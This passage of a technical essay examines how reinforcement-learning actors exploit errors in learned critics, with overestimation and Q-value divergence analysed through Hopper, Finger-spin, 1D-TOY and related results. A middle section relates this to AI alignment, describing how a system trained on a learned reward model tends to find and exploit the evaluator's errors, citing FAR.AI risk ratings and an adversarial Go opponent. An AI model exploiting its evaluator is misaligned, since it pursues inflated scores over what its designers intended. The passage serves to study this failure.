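The growth with d depends on s staying fixed, which is the weakest part of the case. If the slopes shrink like 1/√d, then d·s²/2 stays at 0.08 for every d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' analysis of starting weights would suggest this scaling for a network whose inputs were all actions. A real critic also has state inputs, which make the starting weights smaller still. For random starting weights, the length of the critic's slope in the action directions is proportional to the square root of the share of inputs that are actions, so it is larger in Hopper than in Humanoid, where actions are a smaller share of the inputs.

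A larger overestimate is not always worse, because the range of true values can grow with it. In the quadratic example, the true values across the box range from 0 down to −d. The overestimate grows at the same rate, so it is 8% of the range for every d. In the DeepMind Control Suite, however, nearly all tasks cap the discounted return at 100, whether the robot has two motors or thirty-eight, so an error that grew with d would take up more of that fixed range.

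### Four things that people call dimension

"Low-dimensional control" usually refers to the number of action dimensions, but at least four quantities could affect exploitation. They differ widely in size even in a small task. Their values for Hopper, using networks with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units, are as follows.

| Quantity | Size in Hopper | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The actor's outputs | 3 | How many slopes the actor can follow in one state |
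| The critic's inputs | 14 | How many variables the critic's error can depend on |
| The critic's first internal layer | 400 | How finely the critic's value can vary with the action |
| The actor's parameters | 126,003 | How differently the actor can behave in different states |

The formulas above contain only the first of these, d. Fixing d at a small value does not make the others small.

If a critic has one action input and 400 units in its first layer, the possible actions in a given state trace a single curve through the layer's 400 values. If the units are ReLUs, each can put one bend in the critic's value as the action goes from −1 to 1, so this layer alone allows up to 400 bends. A wider layer allows more without adding an action dimension. Having only one action dimension therefore doesn't rule out many false peaks, though the number of possible bends doesn't show whether training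 produces them.

The actor's number of parameters hardly depends on d. Each output adds 301 weights to the last layer, so an actor for Hopper with one output would still have 125,401 weights. These let the actor respond to a different slope error in each state, as in the earlier example with states A and B. Because states share the weights, the actor can't set its action in each state independently, but it has much more freedom than a single action dimension would suggest. An attacker who changes a single image has no equivalent freedom.

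### How thinly the data cover the actions

A small action space could also protect a critic because the same number of examples covers it more densely, and a critic has less room for error where it has seen many examples. If each action entry is again divided into ten stretches and the replay buffer holds a million transitions, there are on average 100,000 transitions per stretch with d = 1, one per cell with d = 6, and one per 100 billion cells with d = 17.

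Sparse data could also make the slopes less reliable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that their classifiers had much steeper gradients on test images than on training images, and that the difference grew with √n. They suggest that a network tends to return to its initial slopes away from its training data. If critics do the same, a larger d would give the actor more slopes to follow and make them less reliable.

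Counting action cells alone exaggerates the advantage of a small d, though, because the critic has to estimate the value of an action in a particular state. Even Hopper has 11 state inputs, and dividing each into ten intervals gives 100 billion cells before the action is included. Cart-pole has only 4 state inputs, which gives 100,000 cells for state and action together and an average of ten transitions in each. The benefit of having one action dimension is therefore much clearer when the state is also small.

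It also exaggerates the problem for a large d, because the agent collects data close to what the actor is currently doing rather than evenly over the box. When the actor moves to an overrated action, the agent tries that action and records the reward. Training can then correct the critic where the actor was exploiting it, provided that the correction arrives before the actor moves on. With a fixed dataset, the agent can't try the overrated action, so the critic can't be corrected this way.

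### Do the wider arguments about graders depend on dimension?

People who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have a more general version of this worry. If a system learns to raise the score it gets from a learned evaluator, such as a critic, it will tend to find whatever the evaluator scores too highly.

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI rates several approaches by how able the main system is to exploit a helper model and how strong its incentive is to do so. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model gets "medium" for ability, "high" for incentive and "high" for overall risk. Imitation learning gets "low-medium" for overall risk because the system only has to match recorded behaviour. FAR.AI presents the ratings as subjective. It considers computing power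 and how much the main system knows about the helper, but not the number of outputs.

By these criteria, a DDPG actor is well placed to exploit the critic, since it trains only on the critic's value and receives the exact gradient. The essay notes that the adversary might be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training networks in small steps).

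Researchers trained an opponent against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games. A move in Go is one of at most 362 choices, so the opponent had few options each turn but a great many possible sequences of moves. This is some evidence against the idea that a narrow output is safe, but it isn't a close match for actor-critic training, because the opponent learned to beat another player, whereas an actor climbs the gradient of a critic that is still learning.

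The worry is also often raised about plans, because choosing the highest-rated of n plans has the same upward bias as Q-learning's maximum over n actions. The number of action dimensions matters here only because it affects the number of options, which can be huge even when each choice is simple. For example, two possible actions at each of 50 steps make about 10¹⁵ plans. Having only one motor would therefore give little protection to an agent that acts hundreds of times per episode.

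Some people in alignment doubt that a system will search for such mistakes. They argue that habits that worked in the past steer it towards familiar options, so it may never reach an evaluator's serious errors. This partly applies to actors, which start from their current behaviour and do not search the whole action space. But an actor can follow the slope of an error without searching for it, so the objection helps only to the extent that the slope of the true value makes up the larger part of the gradient.

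### What the protection claim predicts

If having few action dimensions protects a critic, giving the actor fewer outputs should reduce the critic's overestimation when everything else stays the same. One could test this by keeping the robot and the critic unchanged, letting the actor control three of six motors, and driving the other three with a fixed controller. If the critic's errors are linear with constant slopes, the false gain should fall by half when the actor goes to a corner of the action box, and by about 30% when it takes a step of fixed length. Comparing Hopper with Humanoid gives much weaker evidence, because the state inputs, rewards and physics change along with the number of action dimensions.

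If having few action dimensions protects a critic, adding dimensions should make it easier to exploit, even if they do nothing. Suppose the action gets ten extra entries that the simulator ignores. The true value has no slope in those directions, so any slope the critic has there is error, and the actor will follow it. The critic's values should then rise further above the measured returns. The returns need not fall, since the extra entries don't affect the robot, unless the false values distort what the critic learns about the original entries.

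In its strict form, the claim is that one or two action dimensions leave too little error to exploit. An ordinary DDPG critic should then stay close to the measured returns in such tasks, and remedies that lower its training targets should not help. One well-measured case of exploitation at d = 1 would refute this version. The milder claim that exploitation gradually worsens as d grows could still hold, and testing it requires a comparison across several values of d.

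If the main causes are instead the size of the state space, the flexibility of an actor with many weights, and training the critic on its own estimates, changing only the number of action dimensions, d, should make little difference. Severe failures should then occur in some tasks with very few action dimensions and be absent from some with many.

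## How does a small overestimate grow until the values diverge?

A single actor update inflates the critic's values only slightly, and the error would rarely matter if it stayed at the action where it arose. But with bootstrapping, an overestimate at one step raises the target for the step before it, which in turn raises the targets for still earlier steps. The error often grows and then levels off, but under some conditions it keeps growing.

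### How errors add up over later steps

A trained critic never satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. Fujimoto and colleagues write the leftover error as δ, the amount by which the target exceeds the critic's value:

Q(s, a) = r + γE[Q(s′, a′)] − δ(s, a)

Here a′ is the policy's next action and E averages over the possible next states. The Q on the right obeys the same equation, so we can replace it with its own reward, next value and error, and then do the same for every later step. The result is

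Q(s₀, a₀) = E[(r₀ − δ₀) + γ(r₁ − δ₁) + γ²(r₂ − δ₂) + …]

The rewards in this sum make up the expected return, so the critic's value equals the expected return minus the discounted sum of all its errors δ from the current step onward. A negative δ means the critic's value is above its own target, and this error raises the values of all the steps that lead there. Each update reduces δ only on one small batch of transitions, and Fujimoto and colleagues note that this gives no guarantee about the size of δ elsewhere.

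Errors of opposite sign partly cancel in the sum. The errors that an actor selects don't cancel, because the actor moves towards actions where the critic is too high. Suppose the critic fits its targets exactly at the stored actions, but at every next state the actor finds an action whose value is too high by an additional b. If B is the bias at the stored actions, the next value in each target is too high by B + b, and discounting multiplies this by γ:

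B = γ(B + b), so B = γb/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, B is 99b, so the bias at the actor's own actions, B + b, is 100b. The sum of errors gives the same answer, since δ is −b at every step and 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 100.

The bias builds up slowly. If the critic fits its targets perfectly after every update, with γ = 0.99 and a target network that moves at τ = 0.005, each update closes τ(1 − γ) = 0.00005 of the remaining distance to 99b. The bias therefore gets halfway there in about 14,000 updates, compared with the million for which Fujimoto and colleagues trained.

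This amplification is large compared with the effect of adding action dimensions. In the quadratic example with slopes of 0.4, increasing the action dimensions from one to seventeen multiplied the overestimate by 17. If the actor gains that overestimate at every next state, the bias at the stored actions settles at the following levels.

| Action dimensions | Overestimate from one step | Settled bias, γ = 0.9 | Settled bias, γ = 0.99 |
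|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 7.92 |
| 17 | 1.36 | 12.24 | 134.64 |

With γ = 0.99, the overestimate for an actor with one output eventually grows to almost six times what an actor with seventeen outputs gains in a single step. Having few dimensions still helps, since the two rows differ by a factor of 17 in every column. But a seemingly harmless one-step error can become serious when the critic passes it back through a long task.

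The factor of 99 applies only if the error recurs at every step. If the actor exploits an overestimate of b at only one next state in ten, the average bias is 9.9b. The factor also shrinks when episodes end. In Hopper, an episode stops when the robot falls, and the target for that last transition is the reward alone. If the end is always 20 steps away, the errors add up to only 18b. HalfCheetah episodes don't end on failure, so every target includes the critic's estimate.

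A lower discount factor also reduces the amplification, to 9 at γ = 0.9. But then a reward 22 steps away counts for only a tenth of its value, so rewards further away have little influence on the policy.

A bias of 99b everywhere would not mislead the actor, because it would raise the value of every action equally, but in practice some states gain more bias than others. Suppose one action leads to a state whose value is 10 too high, and another leads to a state that the critic values correctly. The target for the first action is then 9.9 too high relative to the second, and a critic that fits its targets perfectly will learn this error. The actor shifts towards the first action and so reaches the overrated state more often. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a poor critic rates poor actions highly and the next policy update reinforces them. The value of b therefore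 need not stay constant while the bias accumulates.

### When training moves the target as well

With a fixed b the bias is bounded, so accumulation alone doesn't explain values that grow without limit. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) trace unlimited growth to a process they call self-excitation. They study offline reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on a fixed dataset without acting in the environment.

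Take a single stored transition. Let x stand for the stored state and action, (s, a), and let x* stand for the next state with the actor's choice there, (s′, π(s′)). The critic's error is

u = Q(x) − (r + γQ(x*))

A gradient step treats the target as a constant and moves Q(x) towards it. But the same weights also produce Q(x*), so the step changes the target too. For a small learning rate η, the changes are

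- −η·k(x, x)·u in Q(x)
- −η·k(x*, x)·u in Q(x*)

The function k is the neural tangent kernel. It is the dot product of the critic's gradients with respect to its weights at two inputs, and it measures how strongly an update aimed at one input changes the value at the other. Combining the two changes gives

new u = [1 + η(γk(x*, x) − k(x, x))] · u

The error shrinks if γk(x*, x) is smaller than k(x, x). If γk(x*, x) is larger, the error grows because the target moves away faster than the critic's value approaches it. For example, suppose the critic's value is 1 below its target, and an update raises that value by 0.1 but raises the next state's value by 0.15. With γ = 0.99, the target rises by 0.1485, so the gap widens from 1 to 1.0485. If every update widens the gap by the same factor, it reaches about 114 after 100 updates.

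Values can diverge even with one weight and one action dimension. Let Q = wa in every state and let all rewards be zero, so every true value is zero. The stored action is 0.5 and w starts at 0.1. Because the critic's slope is positive, the actor moves to its maximum action, 1. The critic's value for the stored action is 0.5w, while its target is 0.99w. Training raises w, but each increase of 0.01 adds 0.005 to the value and 0.0099 to the target, so the gap widens. At a learning rate of 0.1, w grows by 2.45% per update and passes 1,000 after about 380 updates.

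Adding action dimensions doesn't change the condition for divergence in this example. Suppose the action has d entries, each with its own weight, and every entry is 0.5 in the data and 1 at the actor's choice. Then k(x, x) and k(x*, x) are both proportional to d, so their ratio is 2 for any d. The values diverge even when d = 1, and a larger d makes them grow faster at a given learning rate.

### Predicting the growth

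With many transitions, u becomes a list of errors, and a matrix replaces the difference in the formula:

A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X)

Each G is a table of kernel values, X holds the stored pairs, and X* holds the next states with the actor's choices. Yue and colleagues prove that the errors diverge exactly when A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, which means that some pattern of errors across the dataset reinforces itself. The proof assumes that the learning rate is very small and that the actor's choices and the relative sizes of the kernel values have stopped changing. Yue and colleagues saw the choices and relative sizes settle in all their runs on recorded robot data, but they don't know why.

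One experiment tested the prediction by varying the discount factor γ in a version of TD3 without slowly updated target networks. Raising γ increased the largest eigenvalue, and the runs where this eigenvalue was positive went on to produce value estimates above a million.

The values can grow faster than exponentially, because larger weights also make the kernel larger. When Yue and colleagues multiplied all the weights of a three-layer network by 5, its output grew about 125-fold and its kernel values about 625-fold. Each increase in the critic's values therefore makes the next update stronger. Under plain gradient descent, the theory predicts that the values become infinite after a finite number of updates.

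One test of this used an agent that moves about a plane in steps of 0.01 and never receives any reward, so the true values are all zero. For a two-layer critic trained on 100 random state-action pairs, the inverse of the error should in theory fall in a straight line. A line fitted to updates 450 to 500 reached zero at update 605, which is when the network's numbers overflowed. With Adam, the usual optimiser, the weights grow at a steady rate instead, and the values of a three-layer critic grow with the cube of the number of updates. The runs on robot data matched this pattern.

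The formula also shows why the values diverge only when several conditions hold together. If the actor's choices resemble the stored actions, k(x*, x) is close to k(x, x), and the factor γ shrinks the error. If the critic is a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair, k(x*, x) is zero. Without bootstrapping, the target contains no estimate that could rise. Researchers call the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and data from a different policy the "deadly triad".

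Yue and colleagues left slowly updated target networks out of their analysis. They also say the analysis does not extend to agents that keep collecting data, because new transitions keep changing the kernel. The analysis therefore explains how DDPG can diverge, but can't predict whether a particular online run will.

### Why actions move to the edge of their range

When values diverged in these experiments, the actors chose actions almost at the limits of the permitted range, much closer to the limits than the actions in the datasets. Yue and colleagues explain this by the fact that a ReLU network becomes a linear function far from its training data. The further an input lies from that data, the more a given change in the weights changes the value the network assigns to it.

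In one calculated example, a network with two inputs and 10,000 hidden units received an update aimed at the point (0.1, 0.2), and the effect at (4, 4) was about 4.5 times as strong as at the target point. The point (4, 4) lies well outside the usual action range of −1 to 1, but the one-weight critic diverges even when the most extreme action in the data is 0.5 and the actor chooses 1.

An update raises the critic's value at a stored action and raises it even more near the edge, so the actor follows the slope towards the edge. The target then contains the edge action's higher value, and the next update raises the stored action's value again. Once the actor reaches the edge it can't go further, so its choice stays the same, as the proof requires. Yue and colleagues found that, in the diverging state, the actor's choice was also the action whose value rose most with each update, so no other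 action could overtake it.

A bounded action range therefore doesn't prevent divergence, because the value at the limit can keep rising. (An action at the limit isn't proof of a faulty critic, since full torque is sometimes the right choice.)

### Hopper with a fixed and with a learning actor

A learning actor can start this loop by moving away from the stored actions. Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much that matters in Hopper, which has three action dimensions. They trained critics with target update rates τ of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, where τ = 1 keeps the target copy identical to the current network. The policy stayed fixed in one set of runs and kept learning from the critic in the other. They tracked the estimated value of a randomly selected state.

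With the fixed policy, the estimates fluctuated more at τ = 1 but converged similarly at all three update rates. When the policy was learning, the values diverged widely if the targets updated quickly. Both sets of runs used a neural critic and bootstrapping, so these alone were not enough to cause divergence here. The values diverged because the learning policy kept moving towards actions that the critic overrated.

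A fixed policy is not always safe, however. In the analysis by Yue and colleagues, the actor's choices have stopped changing by the time the values diverge, but they are at the edge of the action range, where data are scarce. The risk depends on whether the actions in the targets lie far from the data and whether they were selected for their high estimates. The Hopper result comes from one task and one tracked state per curve, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often it operates.

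The one-weight example shows why a slow target helps, and why it may not be enough. If the critic fits its targets exactly after every update, then 0.5w = 0.99w′, where w′ is the weight in the target copy, so the critic's weight is 1.98 times the target's. At τ = 1 the weight nearly doubles with every update. At τ = 0.01 it doubles about every 71 updates, so the values still diverge, only much later. In ordinary training the agent can use that time to collect data that correct the critic. Yue and colleagues found that SAC scored close to zero in online runs on Hopper and Walker when they removed the slow target networks.

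### Finger-spin with many updates on little data

Finger-spin has only two action dimensions, and its discounted return cannot exceed 100 at γ = 0.99. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) used this task to study what happens when an agent trains for a long time on very little data. They collected 1,000 random samples and primed the agent with 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 SAC updates on them before it started to act and gather more data. With batches of 256, the longest priming draws each sample 25,600 times on average, a hundred times as often as an ordinary run with one update per environment step.

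The value estimates started at a reasonable level and then exploded, more severely with longer priming. SAC used two critics in these runs, but taking the smaller of their estimates gives little protection when both are growing.

The critic's values were inflated even on state-action pairs in the data, so simple overfitting is an unlikely explanation. A critic that had memorised 1,000 samples should be accurate on them if its targets were right. But each target includes the critic's value for an action the actor chose, and the data may contain nothing like that action.

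Hussing and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a penalty to the actor's objective for moving away from the stored actions. With the penalty applied during priming, the values diverged much less. The penalty acts on the actor, so this result is direct evidence that the actor's choices caused a large part of the growth. Some divergence remained, perhaps because the penalty pulls the actor towards the stored actions without forcing it to match them.

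The choice of optimiser also affected the divergence. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses the second to scale each step. Hussing and colleagues tried other optimisers during priming, on critics with a smoother activation function than ReLU because ReLU networks had destabilised other parts of the agent. Gradient descent with only the first average almost eliminated the divergence, while RMSProp, which keeps only the second, made it worse than it was with Adam.

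This makes Adam's rescaling a strong contributor, but it can't be a necessary cause, because plain gradient descent also diverged in the zero-reward test by Yue and colleagues. Their theory gives the same condition for divergence under both optimisers. The choice of optimiser changes how fast the values grow, and so how large they get in 100,000 updates. Hussing and colleagues note that critics can learn very slowly without an optimiser like Adam, so part of the apparent stability may just be slow learning.

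Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues (2022) had earlier suggested that a primed agent permanently loses its ability to learn. Many of Hussing and colleagues' agents recovered once they began collecting data, though recovery took longer after more priming. In some runs, the inflated values had to come down before the agent could recover. In others, the values collapsed suddenly and the critic's internal features lost much of their variety. Agents whose features lost too much variety had trouble learning anything further. Hussing and colleagues could prevent the divergence altogether by normalising those features.

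### What new data correct in ordinary training

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed what happens to DDPG in Hopper when the agent can't try the actions that its critic overrates. They trained agents that never acted on data from another DDPG agent, collected in three ways:

- a million steps of experience, gathered during training with strong exploration noise
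- a buffer that the other agent was still filling, with both agents training on it at the same time
- a million transitions from an agent that had already learned the task

The agents that never acted performed far worse than the agents that collected the data. Their value estimates were highly unstable on the first dataset and diverged on the other two.

The shared buffer gives the most informative comparison, because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet only the non-acting agent's values diverged. The acting agent soon tried the actions that its own critic overrated, but neither agent tried the ones that the non-acting agent's critic overrated. Even with only three action dimensions and a million transitions, a critic did not stay accurate when its data came from another agent's policy.

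How much a new transition corrects an overestimate depends on how accurately the critic values the next state. Suppose an action is worth 40 but the critic estimates 60. When the agent tries it, the actual reward and next state are added to the buffer. If the critic values that next state correctly, the new target is 40 on average and the error can disappear. But if the next state's value is also 20 too high, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the target is 40 + 0.99 × 20 = 59.8, which reduces the error of 20 by only 0.2. A bias therefore fades slowly once it has spread to the following states, even though new data can correct an isolated mistake quickly.

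In the one-weight example, a new transition at the actor's own action lowers w only slightly, so such transitions would have to make up more than 96% of the data to stop the growth. A real critic has many weights and can lower its value at one action with less effect on its values at other actions, so it should need far fewer of these transitions.

Overestimates are corrected fastest where the target contains no estimate, such as the transition in which Hopper falls over. Accurate values can then spread back to earlier steps if the buffer contains them. Yue and colleagues point out that complete recordings help prevent divergence because the next state in one transition is the starting state of another and gets its own update. They broke up the recordings by keeping a random 1% of the transitions from Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d datasets. Values then diverged in every offline algorithm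 they tested, including some that keep the actor close to the data.

New data also take time to have an effect. If the buffer holds a million transitions and each batch contains 100, training samples each transition about once every 10,000 updates. Other recent transitions may carry similar information, but the actor keeps changing in the meantime. The problem gets worse when an algorithm makes many updates per environment step to learn more from each sample, because the actor and critic then go through more updates for each new transition.

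Hussing and colleagues trained SAC on the Control Suite's humanoid-run task, which has 21 action dimensions, with 32 updates per step. The values diverged in these runs too, sometimes long after the start, even though new data kept arriving. The critic's training error rose along with the values, so the critic was failing to fit even the data it had. They suspect that divergence depends less on the amount of experience than on how well it covers the possible states and actions. They also found that the update ratio only partly explains divergence. High ratios did almost no harm on some tasks, while on others the values diverged at a single update per step, most often where early rewards were small and uninformative.

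## What has been observed in tasks with one to eight action dimensions?

A critic is less prone to error in ordinary online training, which makes about one update per environment step, than when it is trained on a small fixed dataset or with dozens of updates per step. If having few action dimensions protects a critic, ordinary runs with one or two dimensions should show accurate values and good returns, and both should get worse as the number of dimensions rises to eight.

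### Accurate values with one action dimension

The best evidence that having few action dimensions protects against exploitation comes from Lillicrap and colleagues, who plotted their trained critics' value estimates against test returns. In pendulum and cart-pole, where the agent controls a single number, the estimates were accurate and showed no systematic bias. The estimates were worse in harder tasks, but the actors still learned competent policies.

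These plots don't rule out exploitation, because they would not show an overestimate that misled the actor early in training and then faded. Their arbitrary units also make it impossible to compare the size of the error across tasks. And a critic can be less accurate without overestimating values.

The returns that Fujimoto and colleagues report for two other one-dimensional tasks look equally reassuring. On InvertedPendulum, DDPG and TD3 both scored 1,000, the maximum. On InvertedDoublePendulum, OpenAI's public implementation of DDPG scored 9,356 and TD3 scored 9,337. Fujimoto and colleagues' own re-tuned version of DDPG scored only 8,370. One failed run out of ten could lower the average by that much, but the paper gives no spread for DDPG.

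A perfect score doesn't show that the critic's values are accurate, though, since the actor uses only their slopes.

Lillicrap and colleagues also ran their tasks without target networks, and in these runs having only one action dimension offered much less protection. They scaled the scores so that an agent acting at random gets 0 and a planner with full access to the simulator gets 1. The table shows averages over five runs.

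| Task | d | DDPG | Without target networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-jointed reaching arm (reacherSingle) | 1 | 0.981 | 1.010 |
| Pendulum | 1 | 0.946 | 0.099 |
| Balancing one pole on a cart | 1 | 0.951 | −0.468 |
| Two poles joined end to end on a cart | 1 | 0.272 | 0.143 |
| Two-jointed arm, fixed target | 2 | 0.924 | 0.290 |
| Hopper | 4 | 0.676 | 0.078 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 0.705 | 0.393 |
| Running cheetah (hardCheetah) | 6 | 1.311 | −0.031 |

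Without target networks, agents trained to balance a pole scored worse on average than an agent acting at random. Training can therefore fail badly with one action dimension, though another one-dimensional task, the reaching arm, didn't need target networks. The table reports scores, not the critics' value estimates, so it can't show whether the critics diverged.

Ordinary DDPG's scores don't fall steadily as the number of action dimensions rises. The lowest score in the table is for a one-dimensional task and the highest is for a six-dimensional one. The planner partly explains this, because a score above 1 can mean that the planner did badly. DDPG also scored 0.736 with three poles joined end to end, far above its 0.272 with two, although three poles are surely harder to control.

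### A one-dimensional task that DDPG sometimes fails

*The Problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) introduces 1D-TOY, a task that looks very easy. The agent starts at position 0, the left end of a line, and each action moves it left or right by at most 0.1. An action that would take it past the left end earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so any step to the left from the start is enough, however small. All other actions earn nothing.

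With a standard exploration noise, DDPG succeeded in 94% of runs. That noise starts each episode near zero, so the failures might have come from poor exploration. Matheron and colleagues switched to taking a completely random action on 10% of steps, which gives the agent at least a 5% chance of success on the first step of every episode. About 1% of 10,000 runs still failed after 100,000 steps. In every failed run, the actor had converged to 0.1, a full step to the right, at every position.

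These agents kept finding the reward by chance. After each failed episode of 50 steps, training drew 5,000 stored transitions, and on average more than five of them contained a reward. Success depended on how early the first reward came. Every run that found it within 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87% of the runs that had not found it after 1,600 steps.

A variant called DRIFT has no rewards, so every true value is zero, and its training data are random states and actions. In ten runs, the critic's values fluctuated briefly and then settled, while the actor quickly moved to the edge of its range, 0.1 or −0.1, in every state.

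The true value has no slope in this task, so any slope the actor follows is an error in the critic. This fits the definition of exploitation, and it happened with a single output. The drift cannot reduce the return in DRIFT because there is none to lose. In 1D-TOY, it can move the actor to the wrong edge before the reward has any influence.

Once the actor moves right from every position, it will never earn the reward by itself, so the true value of an action is 1 if that action earns the reward immediately and 0 otherwise. At the starting position, every action below zero has value 1 and the rest have value 0. The value is flat around the actor's own action, 0.1, so the actor receives no gradient. The critic already matches its targets, so it doesn't change either. Matheron and colleagues proved that neither the actor's nor the critic's updates can end this state, which they call a deadlock.

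Matheron and colleagues let the optimal policy collect all data after the first 20,000 steps, but the stuck agents stayed stuck even with this better data, because the critic was still flat at the actor's own action.

Matheron and colleagues say that overestimation doesn't play a key role in the drift. The deadlock can also occur without overestimation, since the critic in their proof is exactly right. When they replaced the actor's gradient step with a search that samples 100 actions and trains the actor towards the one with the highest critic value, the success rate quickly rose to 100%. If inflated critic values had been trapping the actor, a more thorough search for high values should have made the problem worse.

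SAC also solved the task quickly. Matheron and colleagues expect TD3 to share DDPG's weakness, since its actor follows the same kind of gradient.

Errors in the critic affect which runs fail. The actor drifts to the right in about half of all runs, yet only 1% never recover. A neural network can't represent a sudden step, so the critic usually learns a smooth ramp, whose slope leads the actor back to the left. In one failed run, the critic instead learned a dip between 0.1 and the rewarded actions, which left the actor on a false local peak. Because the actor had only one output, it could not go around the dip.

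The same search also beat ordinary DDPG on sparse-reward versions of Reacher and HalfCheetah, although Matheron and colleagues warn that other failures, including overestimation, may contribute to DDPG's weaker results there.

### Measured overestimation in Hopper and Walker2d

Reacher, a two-jointed arm with two action dimensions, shows little sign of exploitation. Its scores are negative because the reward penalizes distance from the target. TD3 scored −3.60 with a standard deviation of 0.56, and the re-tuned DDPG scored −4.01, within one standard deviation of TD3. OpenAI's DDPG scored −6.51, so its settings seem to have lowered its score more than the lack of TD3's remedies did. However, SAC's values exploded in Finger-spin, which also has two action dimensions, after long training on little data.

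Fujimoto and colleagues tracked DDPG's value estimates over a million steps of ordinary training in Hopper, which has three action dimensions, and Walker2d, which has six. In both tasks, the critic very clearly overestimated the returns that the current policy earned.

This is strong evidence that overestimation can occur with only three action dimensions. Unlike the plots by Lillicrap and colleagues, it covers the whole of training. It doesn't establish how the bias depends on d, because Fujimoto and colleagues drew no such curves for the pendulum tasks, Reacher, HalfCheetah or Ant.

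The curves also don't show how much of the bias comes from the actor. DDPG's best average return in Hopper was about half of TD3's, which is consistent with exploitation but could have another cause. The Hopper experiment with fixed and learning actors is better evidence that the actor contributes, though it used faster target updates than ordinary DDPG.

### A control with three numbers that runs away

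A more dramatic case with three dimensions comes from *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (Cohen, Hebner and colleagues, 2026), which trained an actor and a critic to solve control problems with known equations, outside the standard robot tasks. A Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation is the continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation.

Their critic takes only the state x as input, unlike a Q-function, and estimates the future cost from that state. The algorithm rates an action by inserting the critic's slopes with respect to the state into a known formula, the Hamiltonian, which accounts for how the action moves the state, how much randomness it adds and what it costs. The actor then minimises the result. Because the critic doesn't take the action as input, it can't have a false peak at a particular action, but errors in its slopes still affect the actor through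 the formula.

In one problem, the state has ten numbers and the control has three, each between −1,000 and 1,000. The correct controls u₁, u₂ and u₃ all lie between about −1.2 and 1.6. Apart from terms that the actor can't influence, its objective in each state is

(e^a₁ + e^a₂ + e^a₃) · m(x) + (a₁ − u₁)² + (a₂ − u₂)⁴ + (a₃ − u₃)⁶

where m(x) combines the errors in the critic's slopes. With a perfect critic, m(x) is zero and the actor does best by choosing the correct controls. Where m(x) is negative, the exponential terms eventually outweigh the powers, and the objective falls without limit as the controls grow.

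For a single control whose correct value is 0, the objective with m = −1 is a² − e^a. It equals −1 at a = 0, about −123 at a = 5 and about −21,900 at a = 10. With a smaller error of m = −0.01, the objective has a hump around a = 7 that small gradient steps from zero would not cross, but it still falls without limit beyond the hump.

In most runs, the actor's outputs reached the limit of the permitted range. In a typical case, the critic's mean squared error was 0.008, while the actor's was 5,780. The first control usually diverged faster than the third because only a squared term constrained it.

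Lower learning rates often prevented the blow-up, but the solutions were poor. Limiting how much the actor could gain from an implausible estimate worked. If the critic is right, the Hamiltonian has a lowest possible value in each state. Cohen and colleagues changed the objective so that the actor gained nothing by pushing the Hamiltonian more than 10 below that value, and the actor's mean squared error fell to 0.023.

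The number of control dimensions doesn't explain these results. The same method solved a simpler problem with 200 control dimensions with a relative actor error of 1.6%. In another problem with a single control, the actor got stuck far from the optimum, with a mean squared error of 3.35, although the critic's error was only 0.0005. That objective could have several local minima. When Cohen and colleagues removed the control's effect on the randomness, the objective became convex and the actor's error fell to 0.0003.

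In these problems, the shape of the objective mattered far more than the number of dimensions. The result only partly applies to DDPG, because robot tasks rarely contain exponentials, and they limit each action to a narrow range. But it shows that a nearly accurate learned evaluator can still drive an actor with three outputs to extreme values.

### Returns from one to eight dimensions

Fujimoto and colleagues report returns for a wider range of action dimensions than their value curves cover. The table gives the return of each DDPG version as a share of TD3's. The re-tuned version uses the same networks and settings as TD3 but none of its three additions. The table omits Reacher because its returns are negative.

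| Task | d | TD3's return | OpenAI's DDPG | Re-tuned DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 1 | 9,337 | 100% | 90% |
| Hopper | 3 | 3,564 | 57% | 52% |
| Walker2d | 6 | 4,683 | 39% | 66% |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 9,637 | 34% | 89% |
| Ant | 8 | 4,372 | 23% | 20% |

With OpenAI's version, DDPG falls further behind TD3 as d increases, as the protection claim predicts. With the re-tuned version, DDPG does much worse in three-dimensional Hopper than in six-dimensional HalfCheetah, contrary to this pattern. The re-tuned column is the fairer comparison because TD3 shares its settings. The new settings alone, including a tenfold higher learning rate for the actor, raised DDPG from 34% to 89% of TD3's return in HalfCheetah, so a good part of the apparent effect of dimension in the first column must come from the settings.

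Ant has the most action dimensions in the table and the largest gap. Fujimoto and colleagues remark that Ant seems to benefit greatly from any reduction in overestimation. But PPO, whose actor doesn't follow the gradient of a Q-function, also had a low return there. It scored 1,083, against 1,005 and 889 for the two versions of DDPG. An ant that stays upright for a whole episode earns about 1,000, so all three algorithms may have learned little more than to stay upright.

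### What else changes along with the number of dimensions

HalfCheetah and Walker2d both have six action dimensions and 17 state inputs, so something other than dimensionality must explain the difference between 89% and 66%. One possible cause is that Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls. A single bad action can therefore lose hundreds of later rewards, while a HalfCheetah agent can recover from a mistake and keep collecting rewards. The same amount of exploitation could do much more damage in Walker2d and Hopper.

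But falls also help to correct the critic, so it is hard to say whether a task in which the robot can fall should show more overestimation or less.

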